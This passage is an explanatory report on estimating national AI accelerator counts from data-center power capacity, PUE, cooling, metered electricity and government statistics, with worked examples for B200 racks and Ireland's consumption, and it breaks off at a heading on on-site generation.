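# Estimating a country's AI chip count from data-center power, cooling and construction records

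## What is being counted, and why power reveals it

AI accelerators are computer chips specialized for the arithmetic that modern AI systems run on, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. The number a country has is a rough guide to how much AI it can train and run. Chip companies do not consistently publish their sales, so researchers estimate the number from indirect evidence, some of it physical. Accelerators use a great deal of electricity, give off nearly all of it as heat, and sit in large buildings with their own substations and cooling equipment. Electricity meters, grid filings, permits and satellite images each record part of this, and an analyst can use these records to estimate the number of chips.

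Suppose a government declares that it has 100,000 AI chips on its territory. It might do so voluntarily or under a treaty with chip tracking and inspections, such as the one that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes. To judge whether the number is plausible, an outsider who cannot enter the buildings would ask whether the country has the electrical supply and cooling that 100,000 chips need, and whether it has so much more that the declared number looks too small.

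Power can help with these questions because the loads are large. One H100, an Nvidia accelerator, draws up to 700 watts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts (MW). That figure is nearly twice what the chips would draw alone because it comes from Nvidia's data sheet for a complete server. A site with several hundred thousand chips uses about as much power as a small city, and the transmission lines that feed industrial loads that large are visible even in public satellite images. A few racks in a university basement leave no such trace. The method therefore works best on large concentrations of chips and weakens as chips spread over smaller sites.

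### Chips, servers and racks

A government's declaration and an outside estimate have to count the same thing, but it isn't always clear what qualifies as an AI chip. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) checked chips missing from their reference list for low-precision number formats common in AI training, circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices, very fast memory, and a record of having trained a notable AI model. Some chips meet only some of these criteria, so a government and an outsider could both count honestly and still disagree about which chips to include.

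Packaging causes a larger confusion. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 accelerators, and the company's NVL72 system holds 36 superchips, or 72 accelerators. An industry report of 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips" usually means 50,000 B200s, according to *Methodology*, which explains how the research organization Epoch AI builds its public database of AI data centers. A reader who took the figure to mean superchips would count twice as many accelerators.

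Accelerators are installed in servers, which are computers that also contain ordinary processors, memory and networking hardware. Operators stack servers in tall metal cabinets called racks. The NVL72 rack is a little over 2 meters tall, takes up about half a square meter of floor and uses more than 100 kilowatts, while a rack in a data center without AI commonly uses about 10. A data hall is a temperature- and humidity-controlled room that holds many racks, and a building can contain several halls. "Data center" may mean one building or a whole campus. Epoch AI treats neighboring buildings as one data center if they share a hardware owner or operator, and as a rule of thumb it counts buildings less than 10 kilometers apart as neighboring. A permit or a meter may cover only one of those buildings, so an analyst has to check that two figures for the same site cover the same buildings.

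### Power, energy and heat

Power can also be measured for a chip, for a site's IT equipment or for the whole facility. A chip's thermal design power (TDP) is the maximum heat, in watts, that its cooling must remove. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* treats TDP as roughly a chip's highest sustained power draw, since the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. IT power is the power that all the servers, storage and networking equipment at a site can draw. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and the losses from converting the supply into a form that servers can use. The ratio of facility energy to IT energy is the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE).

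The gaps between the layers are large enough to distort a chip count. At the end of November 2026, the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database had 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. Less than half of the power in an AI data center goes to the accelerators themselves (Ostrovsky 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). Dividing a site's facility power by the TDP of one chip would therefore give more than twice the number of chips that the site can run.

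These figures are capacities, and actual consumption is lower. Average draw at the sites Epoch AI covers is typically 60 to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

Power also differs from energy. Megawatts measure how fast a site uses electricity, and megawatt-hours (MWh) measure how much it has used. A data hall that draws a steady 10 MW uses 240 MWh in a day. A hall that draws 20 MW for twelve hours and nothing for the other twelve uses the same amount but needs twice the electrical and cooling equipment. Electricity bills and national statistics usually give megawatt-hours, while permits and equipment specifications give megawatts. An analyst can calculate average power from a bill but has to look elsewhere for the peak.

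Heat gives a second way to estimate the same quantity. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) explains that computation turns electricity into heat, which operators must remove to keep the equipment reliable. The size of the cooling plant therefore has to match the load. Data centers with much lower power densities need only large fans and air conditioners. In a modern AI hall, a liquid picks up heat from metal plates on the chips and passes it to water, which carries it to chillers or cooling towers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* adds that an AI data center's higher power density means the cooling equipment has to stand outside the building, where satellites can photograph it.

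Computing capacity needs its own unit because chips can differ greatly in speed. It is usually measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match the chips' peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Slower chips convert to fewer H100-equivalents than their actual number. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts Huawei's 2025 output at about 800,000 Ascend chips, or 530,000 H100-equivalents. A government that declares a number of chips and an analyst who publishes H100-equivalents can therefore report different figures for the same hardware.

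### Four totals

A country's chip count can mean the number of chips it owns, the number installed in racks, the number switched on, or the number its buildings could hold.

Ownership is the broadest of these in one respect, because it includes chips in warehouses and in transit. It also includes chips abroad, since American cloud companies commonly build data centers in other countries. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes ownership estimates that go by company and do not track where the chips are. A declaration about a territory has to include foreign-owned chips there and exclude chips that domestic companies keep elsewhere. A chip's location also doesn't show who uses it, because customers can rent many of these systems remotely, as Pilz and colleagues note.

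Within one territory, there cannot be more chips running than installed, or more installed than there are chips or places to put them. Either the chips or the places can be in surplus. TechRadar reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips in inventory that he could not plug in because it lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings ready for hardware. *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026), a TechSpot article that draws on internal emails seen by Business Insider, reports that Amazon expected about $5 billion worth of Nvidia racks in August 2026 alone. Some of its American sites did not have the power to run them, so the racks went into warehouses. In other places, the buildings are ready before the chips arrive. Epoch AI allows weeks or months between the delivery of hardware and its first use, even where there is no power shortage.

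Each kind of record bears on a different total:

| Record | Total it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity meter | Chips switched on | Whether many chips were idling or fewer were working hard |
| Cooling plant, substation, backup generators | Chips the buildings could hold | How many racks are full |
| Grid requests and building permits | Chips that planned buildings could hold | Whether the owner builds to plan |
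| Sales and delivery records | Chips owned | Where the chips are and whether they run |
| Inspection or the operator's inventory | Chips installed | Chips kept at other sites |

The installed total is the hardest to observe from outside the building. An analyst without an inventory can only place it between the number of chips that appear to be running and the number the building could support. Power evidence can't be used to detect chips stored in a warehouse, because they draw no power and need no cooling. An analyst can find those only through sales records, shipping records or a visit.

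### Ceilings, floors and best estimates

The true total cannot be above the ceiling or below the floor if the evidence and assumptions behind those bounds hold. The best estimate is the analyst's single most likely figure and lies between them.

Records of capacity tend to give upper limits on the chip count, because engineers build for the worst case. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, a 2026 analysis, models a data center's power supply by assuming that every server draws its maximum at once, using a cooling overhead near the highest of the year, and adding a 5% margin for component failures. This supply exceeds the everyday load, so a chip count based on it will usually be too high, but the count is still an upper limit on how many chips the supply can run at full power.

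A ceiling of this kind applies only to the site and the total it was calculated for. Adding up the ceilings of all known sites does not cap the national number, since there may be sites that nobody has found, and it does not cap the chips in storage. A floor for the known sites, however, is also a floor for the country. If good evidence puts 300,000 running chips at three known sites, the country has at least 300,000 chips.

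Amazon designs the Trainium2 accelerator for its own data centers, and You and colleagues estimated the number of these chips in this way. Satellite analysis and company statements put about 1.3 million of them at two campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, around the start of 2026. Amazon had others elsewhere, so this was a minimum. Amazon's revenue from renting out Trainium2 had jumped as the campuses opened, which suggested that the two sites held more than half of the rented fleet. Estimates of factory output also pointed to a total not far above the number at the two campuses. The researchers judged 4 million or more unlikely, considered 2 to 3 million plausible and used 2.5 million as their best estimate.

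The lower end of that range is more reliable than the upper end because it is based mostly on buildings that anyone can photograph. The upper end is based on revenue and production estimates, and You et al. write that one of these now looks too low. The lower end is also more reliable as a count of chips acquired than of chips running. You et al. could not confirm that all the chips at the Indiana campus were running, but thought it very likely that Amazon had already acquired them.

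### From a record to a number of chips

An analyst can estimate a data center's chip count from a record such as a filing that gives the maximum power the site may draw from the grid. If the site has no generation of its own, the analyst treats this figure as an upper limit on facility power. Subtracting cooling, conversion losses and lighting leaves IT power. The analyst then subtracts any IT power that serves ordinary computing, such as web hosting or file storage, and any set aside for empty rack positions. The remainder is the power available to installed AI servers. The analyst divides it by the power that each chip accounts for, including its share of the server and network around it. This last step requires a judgment about which chip model the site uses.

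Other records enter the chain at a later step or change one of its steps. Metered consumption already accounts for empty racks, which draw no power, but the analyst then has to allow for how heavily the installed chips were used. A cooling plant's capacity falls between IT power and facility power because the plant also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. When an operator publishes its chip count, the analyst can run the chain in reverse to predict the site's power, as Epoch AI does to check its estimates from cooling equipment.

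Cooling overhead is easy to count twice or leave out when it is unclear whether a power figure covers the IT equipment alone or the whole site. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026), which estimates the electricity use of AI data centers, starts with reported IT power or validated site power. Where neither exists, it reconstructs power from racks, floor space, buildings or accelerators, and it uses ambiguous power figures only as a last resort. It adds cooling overhead only where the starting figure describes IT equipment alone. It also avoids taking the largest available figure by default, which would push the estimates upward.

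To estimate the total for a whole country, the analyst repeats this for each site, adds up the results and makes an allowance for undiscovered sites. That allowance has to come from evidence outside the power records. Epoch AI, for example, compares the computing capacity at its known sites with its separate estimate of all AI chips sold. On December 3, 2026, it estimated that its known sites held 46% of the world's deployed AI compute.

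## From facility power to a number of chips

The steps that lead from a site's facility power to a chip count can be written as one formula:

chips = facility power / (peak PUE × TDP × server overhead × IT overhead)

When Epoch AI knows a site's power but not its quantity of hardware, it estimates the number of chips using peak PUE, IT overhead, server overhead and TDP. Peak PUE is the ratio of facility power capacity to IT power capacity, so dividing facility power by it gives IT power. IT overhead is total IT power divided by the power of the AI servers, and it accounts for the network switches and storage outside those servers. Server overhead is the power of a whole AI server divided by the power of its accelerators, and it accounts for the server's other parts. TDP covers only the accelerator.

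The formula assumes that every chip draws its rated maximum power, so it suits records of capacity but would undercount chips if applied to a meter reading. It also assumes that the racks are full and that all the IT power serves AI.

### The power around each chip

Server overhead can be calculated from manufacturers' data sheets. Nvidia lists the maximum power of its DGX H100, a server with eight H100s, as about 10.2 kilowatts (kW). It rates each H100 at up to 700 watts, or 5.6 kW for all eight. Dividing 10.2 by 5.6 gives a server overhead of about 1.82.

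The same calculation works for the GB200 NVL72, the rack with 72 B200 chips. Supermicro, which builds these racks, lists a total power supply capacity of 132 kW and an operating power of 125 to 135 kW. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis, on its specification page *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, gives a TDP of 1,200 watts per chip, or 86.4 kW for all 72. Dividing 132 by 86.4 gives a server overhead of 1.53.

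Epoch AI sets IT overhead at 1.14 for all chip types, after consulting experts and studying Nvidia's reference design for the GB200 rack. Multiplying 1.53 by 1.14 gives 1.74, the combined factor Epoch AI takes from this system. The two ends of Supermicro's operating range would give 1.65 and 1.78 instead, which changes a chip count by 6% at most. The 1.14 is harder for an outsider to check, because it is based partly on expert opinion and because the amount of storage and networking differs between sites.

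The 1.82 factor covers only the server, while 1.74 also includes the equipment outside it, so the two aren't directly comparable. On the same basis as the 1.74, the H100 system's factor would be about 2.08. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains the power figures in a separate database of AI computing clusters, multiplies TDP by 1.82 and by PUE, with no further IT overhead. Because 10.2 kW is the maximum for a single server, this method probably leaves out some equipment between servers and gives a power figure about 12% lower than the full formula would.

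An analyst who knows the power of the whole server doesn't need the chip's TDP. A 132 kW GB200 rack with 72 chips uses 1.83 kW per chip, whatever share of that the chip itself draws. This is useful because the same chip can have different TDPs in different servers. Nvidia's *HGX B200 PCF Summary* gives a limit of 1,000 watts for B200s in its eight-chip servers, compared with 1,200 in the GB200 rack. Nvidia's *DGX B200 Datasheet* (2026) lists about 14.3 kW for one of the eight-chip servers, which is 1.79 kW per chip and a server overhead of 1.79. The two systems need almost the same power per chip, but an analyst who multiplied the eight-chip server's 1,000 watts by the GB200 rack's overhead of 1.53 would get only 1.53 kW per chip and overcount the chips by about 20%.

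Factors for hardware from companies other than Nvidia are less certain. Epoch AI could not find a TDP for some Chinese chips or for Google's TPU v5p, and it applies the combined factor of 1.74 for Nvidia's GB200 to non-Nvidia servers. A count for a country that relies on Huawei's chips would therefore depend on a ratio from an Nvidia rack.

### A 100 MW facility

Suppose a site has 100 MW of facility power and all of its AI servers are GB200 racks. Each B200 accounts for 1,200 × 1.74 = 2,088 watts of IT power. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the site has 83.3 MW of IT power, enough for about 40,000 chips. With a peak PUE of 1.4, it has 71.4 MW, enough for about 34,000.

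With cooling included, each chip in this example needs about 2.5 kW at the lower PUE. SemiAnalysis gives an "all-in" figure of 1.87 kW, which includes a share of the cooling. At that figure, the same site could run 53,000 chips. But 1.87 kW is only 2% above the chip's share of the rack's power-supply capacity, which is too little to cover both the maximum load and its cooling. SemiAnalysis uses the figure to calculate the energy needed to generate text, so it is probably typical running power. At full rated load, the site could run 40,000 chips. An operator could install more if it expected its chips to draw less or set them to a lower limit.

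### Annual PUE and peak PUE

*Power Usage Effectiveness*, a reference page from the engineering association IEEE, explains that operators report PUE as an annual average because cooling demand changes with the seasons. That average suits an estimate based on a year's electricity bill, but grid connections and cooling plants must be sized for the hottest days, so an estimate based on their capacity should use peak PUE.

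According to Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption*, its data centers had an average PUE of 1.09 in 2025. Its campus in Storey County, Nevada, averaged 1.09 in the first quarter and 1.22 in the third. These are three-month averages, so PUE on the hottest afternoon was presumably higher. If an analyst used Google's annual average of 1.09 instead of a peak PUE of 1.2, the estimated count for the 100 MW facility would rise from 40,000 chips to 44,000.

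Epoch AI uses a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other operators, unless it has evidence for a different value at a site. These defaults are judgments. For the 1.4 default, it cites an average annual PUE of 1.44 for data centers of 30 MW or more, from the Uptime Institute, an advisory company that surveys data center operators every year. It also cites a SemiAnalysis assumption of 1.35 for a typical colocation site, where the owner rents space to other companies. Google's average PUE, plus an allowance for hot weather, supports the 1.2 default.

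Epoch AI's peak figure of 1.4 is slightly below the average annual figure of 1.44 that *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2025* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) gives for sites of 20 MW and above. A peak figure should be higher than an annual one, so Epoch AI is in effect assuming that new AI sites are more efficient than the large data centers in the survey. That seems reasonable, since the survey includes many older buildings. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found an average of 1.52 across all respondents and 1.45 for their largest sites, and reported that recent buildings routinely reach 1.3 or better where the design and climate allow.

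The 1.52 average counts a small server building and a huge campus equally. A national chip estimate starts from megawatts, so it needs an average in which larger sites count for more. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) calculates such an average as 1.36.

### Climate, cooling and the operator

The 2024 and 2026 editions of a US government-funded study use simulations to estimate PUE. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith et al., 2024) modeled nine cooling systems with data from 965 US weather stations. Systems that could use cool outside air or water instead of mechanical refrigeration tended to have a lower PUE. Air-cooled chillers use no water but need more electricity than systems that evaporate water. Liquid cooling at the chip can work with warmer water, so the chillers run fewer hours a year.

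The kind of facility made more difference than the cooling system. Shehabi and colleagues assumed that backup battery systems pass on 77 to 85% of the power they receive in small data centers, compared with 90 to 99% at AI sites and the largest cloud companies' sites. Small sites also keep temperature and humidity within narrower limits, which takes more energy.

*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) used the same method and estimated an average PUE of 1.145 for American AI facilities in 2024, compared with 1.45 for all American data centers. The AI figure is a modeled annual average, and real sites probably have a somewhat higher PUE. Shehabi and colleagues note that their simulations assume equipment works as designed, which is rarely true. They give the example of some air conditioners adding moisture to a room while others remove it.

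The operator matters for a related reason. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey compares the largest data center companies in *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, which he published on his website in 2026 with funding from Amazon's cloud business. He points out that a company that controls both the servers and the building can design them together, while a landlord has to provide cooling for many customers whose equipment has different needs. This supports Epoch AI's use of separate defaults, although the landlord's default should apply to a cloud company that rents space.

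New sites can start with a high PUE, probably because a partly filled building has to run pumps, fans and electrical equipment for few servers. Google's campus in Inzai, Japan, went from 1.15 in the last quarter of 2024 to 1.07 a year later. Google's London campus, which did not yet have a full year of data, was at 1.26 at the start of 2026. Many AI data centers are new, so an average PUE from mature sites may be too low for them in their first year.

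### China and Europe

There is less evidence for other countries. *Mapping PUE trends by data center region, age and size* (Dietrich and Donnellan, 2025) uses 519 data centers from Uptime's survey, about 5% of the world's known total. In China, 78% of the sites had a PUE below 1.5, compared with about half in Europe. Worldwide, 67% of sites above 20 MW had a PUE below 1.5, compared with 37% of those under 1 MW.

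Among Chinese sites between 11 and 20 years old, 57% reported a PUE below 1.3, compared with only about a third of newer ones. This is odd because newer buildings are usually more efficient, so the older group may contain few sites or unusually good ones. The survey is reasonable evidence that a large Chinese site can have a PUE below 1.5, but a poor basis for assuming in a chip count that Chinese sites are more efficient than American ones.

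German law gives some guidance on the PUE of newer data centers. *Large data centers are mostly more efficient, analysis confirms* (Davis, 2024) describes a 2023 act that requires a PUE of 1.2 or less from data centers opening from July 2026. Existing sites must reach 1.5 by July 2027 and 1.3 by July 2030. These limits are annual, so PUE can be higher on a hot day. Dietrich and Donnellan found that far fewer sites worldwide meet 1.3 than 1.5, so an older German site may not yet meet the 2030 limit.

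### When an operator reports its own PUE

An operator's reported PUE can be accurate but wrong for this calculation, partly because companies draw the boundary of the facility differently. Google's *Helping businesses save energy in the cloud*, an older page, gives a company average of 1.10, including all sources of overhead. Google adds that its best site could have claimed less than 1.06 under a looser interpretation common in the industry. Where power is measured also matters. The IEEE page describes methods ranging from readings at the utility meter to readings at each device, with more detailed measurement giving more accurate results.

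A published PUE may also describe a different site from the one being estimated. Google includes a campus in its average only once it reaches stable operation. Davis notes that the low values cloud companies claim do not always apply to a customer's work, because some of it runs in rented buildings with a higher PUE. Operators also have reasons to prefer the most flattering method the rules permit, because of legal limits and marketing.

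If the reported PUE is too low, the estimates of IT power and chip count will be too high. That is acceptable for a ceiling, but a floor needs a PUE near the top of the plausible range for the site. The error is limited because PUE cannot fall below 1 and is rarely very high at large modern sites. The table applies a range of PUE values to the 100 MW facility. It includes annual averages to show how much the count would change if an analyst used them by mistake.

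| PUE used | Where the value comes from | IT power | B200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Physical minimum, with no overhead at all | 100 MW | 48,000 |
| 1.09 | Google, annual average for 2025 | 92 MW | 44,000 |
| 1.2 | Epoch AI, peak, largest cloud companies | 83 MW | 40,000 |
| 1.36 | Uptime Institute, annual average weighted by capacity | 74 MW | 35,000 |
| 1.4 | Epoch AI, peak, other operators | 71 MW | 34,000 |
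| 1.52 | Donnellan and colleagues, annual average per site | 66 MW | 32,000 |

Even choosing wrongly between Google's average and the survey's changes the chip count by less than 40%, and choosing wrongly between Epoch AI's two defaults changes it by about 15%.

### From a declared count back to power

To test a declared count, an analyst multiplies where the formula divides:

facility power = chips × TDP × server overhead × IT overhead × peak PUE

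If a government declared 100,000 B200s in GB200 racks, those chips would need about 209 MW of IT power. The facilities would need about 251 MW at a peak PUE of 1.2, or 292 MW at 1.4. The declaration has to include the chip model, since 100,000 H100s would need only 174 to 203 MW at the same PUEs. The lower figure of about 130 MW in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* covers only the servers.

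When site details are unknown, a single multiplier can replace all three overheads. Epoch AI multiplies TDP by 2.5 to estimate the facility power needed by all the AI chips that the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. The result is about 30 GW, close to New York State's peak electricity demand. The multiplier is slightly above the 2.44 obtained by multiplying 1.74 by a PUE of 1.4. Like the full formula, the multiplier gives the power needed if all the chips ran at full load at once.

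Epoch AI trusts power estimates based on a known chip count more than those based on cooling equipment. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, it compared six figures for facility power, some reported directly and others calculated from chips or cooling. The figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Using 190 MW instead would raise the estimated chip count by 29%, about twice the effect of choosing the wrong default PUE.

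## Metered electricity: what consumption histories show

A utility's meter records the electricity a site uses, and the monthly bill gives the total in megawatt-hours. Modern meters also store interval readings, which give the energy used in each 15- or 30-minute period. Many large customers also pay a charge for their peak demand, which is the highest average power over any one interval in the month.

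Suppose a data center uses 30,000 MWh in a 30-day month and has a peak demand of 60 MW. Dividing the energy by the month's 720 hours gives an average power of 41.7 MW, about 70% of the peak. The peak is closer to what the chips draw at full load, so an analyst can use it with their rated power to estimate the number of chips. An estimate based on the average power has to use the average draw per chip, which is lower than the rated power and less certain.

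Outsiders rarely see metered consumption data for a single site, but they can more easily find annual national totals, in gigawatt-hours (GWh) or terawatt-hours (TWh, a thousand GWh). A year has 8,760 hours, so 1 TWh a year is an average of 114 MW.

### What governments count

Ireland has the most direct figures. Its Central Statistics Office (CSO) adds up meter readings from data centers and has quarterly totals going back to 2015. In *Data Centres Metered Electricity Consumption 2025*, released in July 2026, the CSO reported 7,663 GWh for the year, or 23% of all metered electricity in the country. The source data do not label data centers, so the CSO identifies them by searching customer names for known operators, reading industry reports and checking what business the heaviest users are in.

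These methods should catch nearly every large site. They could miss a small one with an unfamiliar name, and they would probably count a server room inside a bank's offices as part of the bank's consumption. The CSO also publishes the total consumption of "Large Energy Users", a category that includes the significant data centers. That total was 10,812 GWh in 2025. Even if data centers used all of it, their consumption would be only 41% above the published data-center figure.

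The European Union collects its figures from operators. The European Commission (2025) called the lack of actual consumption data a fundamental challenge in regulating data centers, and it now runs a database to fill the gap. The Commission explains that a 2023 law requires data centers with a power demand above 500 kW to report. Many operators lacked sufficient or accurate data in the first round, according to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*. A total with missing or unreliable entries can't be used as an upper bound. Leaving out a single site below the threshold matters less, since 500 kW of IT power would run about 240 B200s at full load. A thousand such sites could hold 240,000, although most small data centers probably have few AI chips or none.

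China's National Energy Administration publishes a monthly figure for electricity used by "internet data services". Its October release, *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026), gives 89.2 TWh for the first ten months of 2026, 40.8% more than a year earlier. The figure for October alone was 9.9 TWh, an average of 13.3 GW. The release places the category within the service sector but does not define it. If the category follows each customer's line of business, as its name suggests, it would leave out computing halls owned by banks, factories or universities, and 13.3 GW would be too low to use as a ceiling on China's data-center power.

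The United States has no comparable measured total. In March 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, began three voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies with data centers in those areas and planned to ask each about at least one site. The EIA's administrator wrote to senators the next month that the pilots were a necessary step toward a mandatory national survey.

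The agency proposed that survey on November 27. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the survey would cover data centers with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW, enough to power about 480 B200s, and that the agency expects 1,400 responses a year. The first round would run in 2027 and cover 2026. It is unclear from the notice whether operators would have to respond.

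A survey of data centers will miss many servers in other buildings. In the high-demand case of the EIA's long-range model, American servers use 818 TWh in 2050, of which 581 TWh is in the building category that contains stand-alone data centers. The other 237 TWh, or 29%, is in offices, hospitals, shops and other commercial buildings. This projection covers all servers, and AI servers are probably more concentrated in dedicated buildings because of the power and cooling they need.

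### How many chips Ireland's electricity could run

Ireland's 7,663 GWh in 2025 is an average of 875 MW. To find the largest number of chips this could supply, an analyst can assume that all of it went to AI and that the buildings were very efficient. At Google's annual PUE of 1.09, that leaves 803 MW of IT power. If every chip was a B200 in a GB200 rack, accounting for 2,088 watts at full load, this would supply about 384,000 chips.

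This number is the maximum only if the chips ran at full load all year. If they averaged 60% of their rated power, the same electricity would run 640,000 of them. Smith and colleagues assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power. At that rate, Ireland could have powered 1.9 million idle chips. No company would buy chips to leave them idle, but we can't rule this out from the annual total alone.

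The true number is probably far below all of these figures, because much of Ireland's load is older than the current generation of AI chips. Data centers there already used 4,012 GWh in 2021, before Nvidia released the H100, which is 52% of the 2025 total. Their average load has grown by 417 MW since then, enough for 183,000 B200s at full load. Even that count is too high if the older load stayed with ordinary computing, since web hosting and file storage also grew. But it isn't a strict upper limit, because operators can replace old servers with AI chips.

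| Assumption about Ireland's 2025 consumption | B200s it could run |
|---|---|
| All AI, chips idle all year | 1.9 million |
| All AI, chips at 60% of rated power | 640,000 |
| All AI, chips at full load | 384,000 |
| Only the growth since 2021 is AI, chips at full load | 183,000 |

The top row's figure is about ten times the bottom row's, though both use the same meter readings. The readings also give no minimum chip count, since Ireland could have used 7,663 GWh without a single AI chip. They do rule out some claims, such as that a million B200s ran at full load all year, which would have taken more electricity than the meters recorded. To narrow the estimate, an analyst needs to know which sites do AI work and how heavily they use their chips.

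### The American total comes from a model

Smith and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory calculated that American data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, an average of about 22 GW. They based the figure on equipment sales, not meter readings.

They started with shipments of servers and accelerators as estimated by the market research firm IDC. By assuming how long each kind of server stays in use, five years for those with accelerators, they worked out how many were running. For 2024, the model has 30.9 million servers, including 4.2 million with accelerators. It then gives each type of server an average power:

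average power = (operational power × utilization) + (idle power × (1 − utilization))

Operational power is what the server draws while working, and utilization is the share of its computing capability that it uses over the year. Smith and colleagues multiplied the averages by the number of servers, added storage and networking equipment, and applied a PUE. They left out cryptocurrency mining.

Each input is uncertain. Analysts often estimate shipments by dividing a chip company's revenue by an assumed average price. IDC has no separate US figure for custom accelerators such as Google's TPUs, so it assigns the worldwide total to the United States, even though Google rents out TPUs located in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Taiwan. In the forecast for 2030, assuming higher idle power and utilization for servers that answer users' requests raises US data-center electricity use by 21% with the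 same number of servers.

Because the total is modeled, its history can change when the inputs do. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) gives the laboratory's earlier figure for 2023 as 176 TWh. In the laboratory's new report, consumption grows by 14% from 2023 to 2024, which implies about 168 TWh for 2023. The difference comes mainly from lower reported GPU shipments and new assumptions about how AI servers are used. Ireland's metered figures have been revised much less. No quarterly figure since 2015 changed by more than 2 GWh between the CSO's *Data Centres Metered Electricity Consumption 2024* (2025) and its 2026 release.

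The 192 TWh figure is still useful for planning the electricity grid, but using it to estimate the number of American chips would be circular. An analyst who divided it by the power per chip would mostly get IDC's shipment estimates back.

A separate study led by Harvard researchers looked only at hyperscale data centers, the very large sites that cloud companies typically run. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers Used 1.8% of Electricity in 2024-25* (2026), it estimated that 403 of them used 82 TWh over twelve months. If both estimates are roughly right, more than half of American data-center electricity goes to other sites. A count limited to hyperscale sites would miss a lot of computing, though these estimates don't show how much of it is AI.

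### Dating equipment from a rise in load

A series of meter readings can show when equipment started running. Suppose a site draws a steady 20 MW for a year, then climbs to 60 MW over six weeks and stays there. The operator most likely switched on about 40 MW of new equipment and cooling. That equipment would have arrived by the end of the six weeks, though it may have sat unused before then. This also rules out chip models that went on sale later.

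Interval readings help show whether a rise in consumption comes from new servers or heavier use of existing ones. Idle servers still draw power, so new ones usually raise the site's lowest readings as well as its highest. If only the highest readings rise, the operator has probably given existing machines more work. This test is weaker at a site that trains AI models around the clock, where there may be no quiet hours to compare.

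National series also show steps, which are easier to see after converting each quarter's energy to average power, because quarters differ in length. Irish data centers used 1,069 GWh in the last quarter of 2021 and 1,194 GWh in the first quarter of 2022, which was two days shorter. Average power rose from 484 to 553 MW, and this 69 MW rise is the largest quarterly increase in the series.

The CSO observed a slowdown in the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, when consumption in gigawatt-hours fell slightly from the previous quarter. But the same conversion shows that average power rose both times, from 753 to 760 MW in 2024 and from 829 to 843 MW in 2025.

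An outsider can't trace the 2022 increase to one delivery of equipment, because the national total combines many sites. Echo Live's *Data centres increased electricity consumption by 30% in 2022* reported that existing data centers had used more electricity that year and new ones had joined the grid. Without readings for each site, an outsider can't tell how much of the 69 MW came from the new data centers.

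Weather can also hide growth. China's internet data services used 9.9 TWh in July 2026, according to China Daily's *Power use up in EV charging sector* (2026), and the same amount in October. Both months have 31 days, but cooling usually takes more electricity in July, so the computers themselves probably used more in October.

Figures for a smaller area are more informative. Gui'an New Area, in the southwestern province of Guizhou, is one of China's main data-center clusters. Its data centers used 3.367 TWh in the first ten months of 2026, 41% more than in the same period of 2025, according to the state broadcaster's news service in *前10月全社会用电量同比增长3.7% 制造业不断向新而行* (2026). That is an average of 461 MW, 135 MW more than a year earlier. An analyst could compare this increase with satellite images of the cluster to see which buildings opened during the year.

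The broadcaster added that AI made up 98% of Guizhou's computing capacity. AI chips' share of the electricity could be much lower, because an AI chip does far more calculations per watt than an ordinary processor.

### Shared meters and confidential records

One meter often serves several users. In a colocation building, the landlord's meter may cover dozens of customers, of whom perhaps one has AI chips. On a university campus, one connection may supply both laboratories and dormitories. A large campus may also have several connections, and an analyst may find the records for only some of them.

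The proposed American survey's definitions address part of this. The survey would count a clearly separated computing area inside a larger building as a data center and would cover campuses whose buildings share power and cooling, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). To answer accurately, an operator would need a separate meter for the computing area. The outlet also reports that Congress passed a bill on December 1 requiring the EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, on which utilities already report their sales. The utilities' figures would provide a check on what operators report.

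Outsiders may not be able to see even good site records. Voltgrid News reports that the EIA would publish its results only as totals, under a 2018 law on statistical confidentiality. When Charis Papaevangelou requested site data from the European Commission's database, the Commission raised commercial confidentiality, and Papaevangelou then submitted a narrower request for anonymized records. Those records would show how many large sites there are and how much electricity each one uses, but an analyst would struggle to match them to buildings, and so to the satellite images and permits that could show which sites do AI work.

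### Power generated on site

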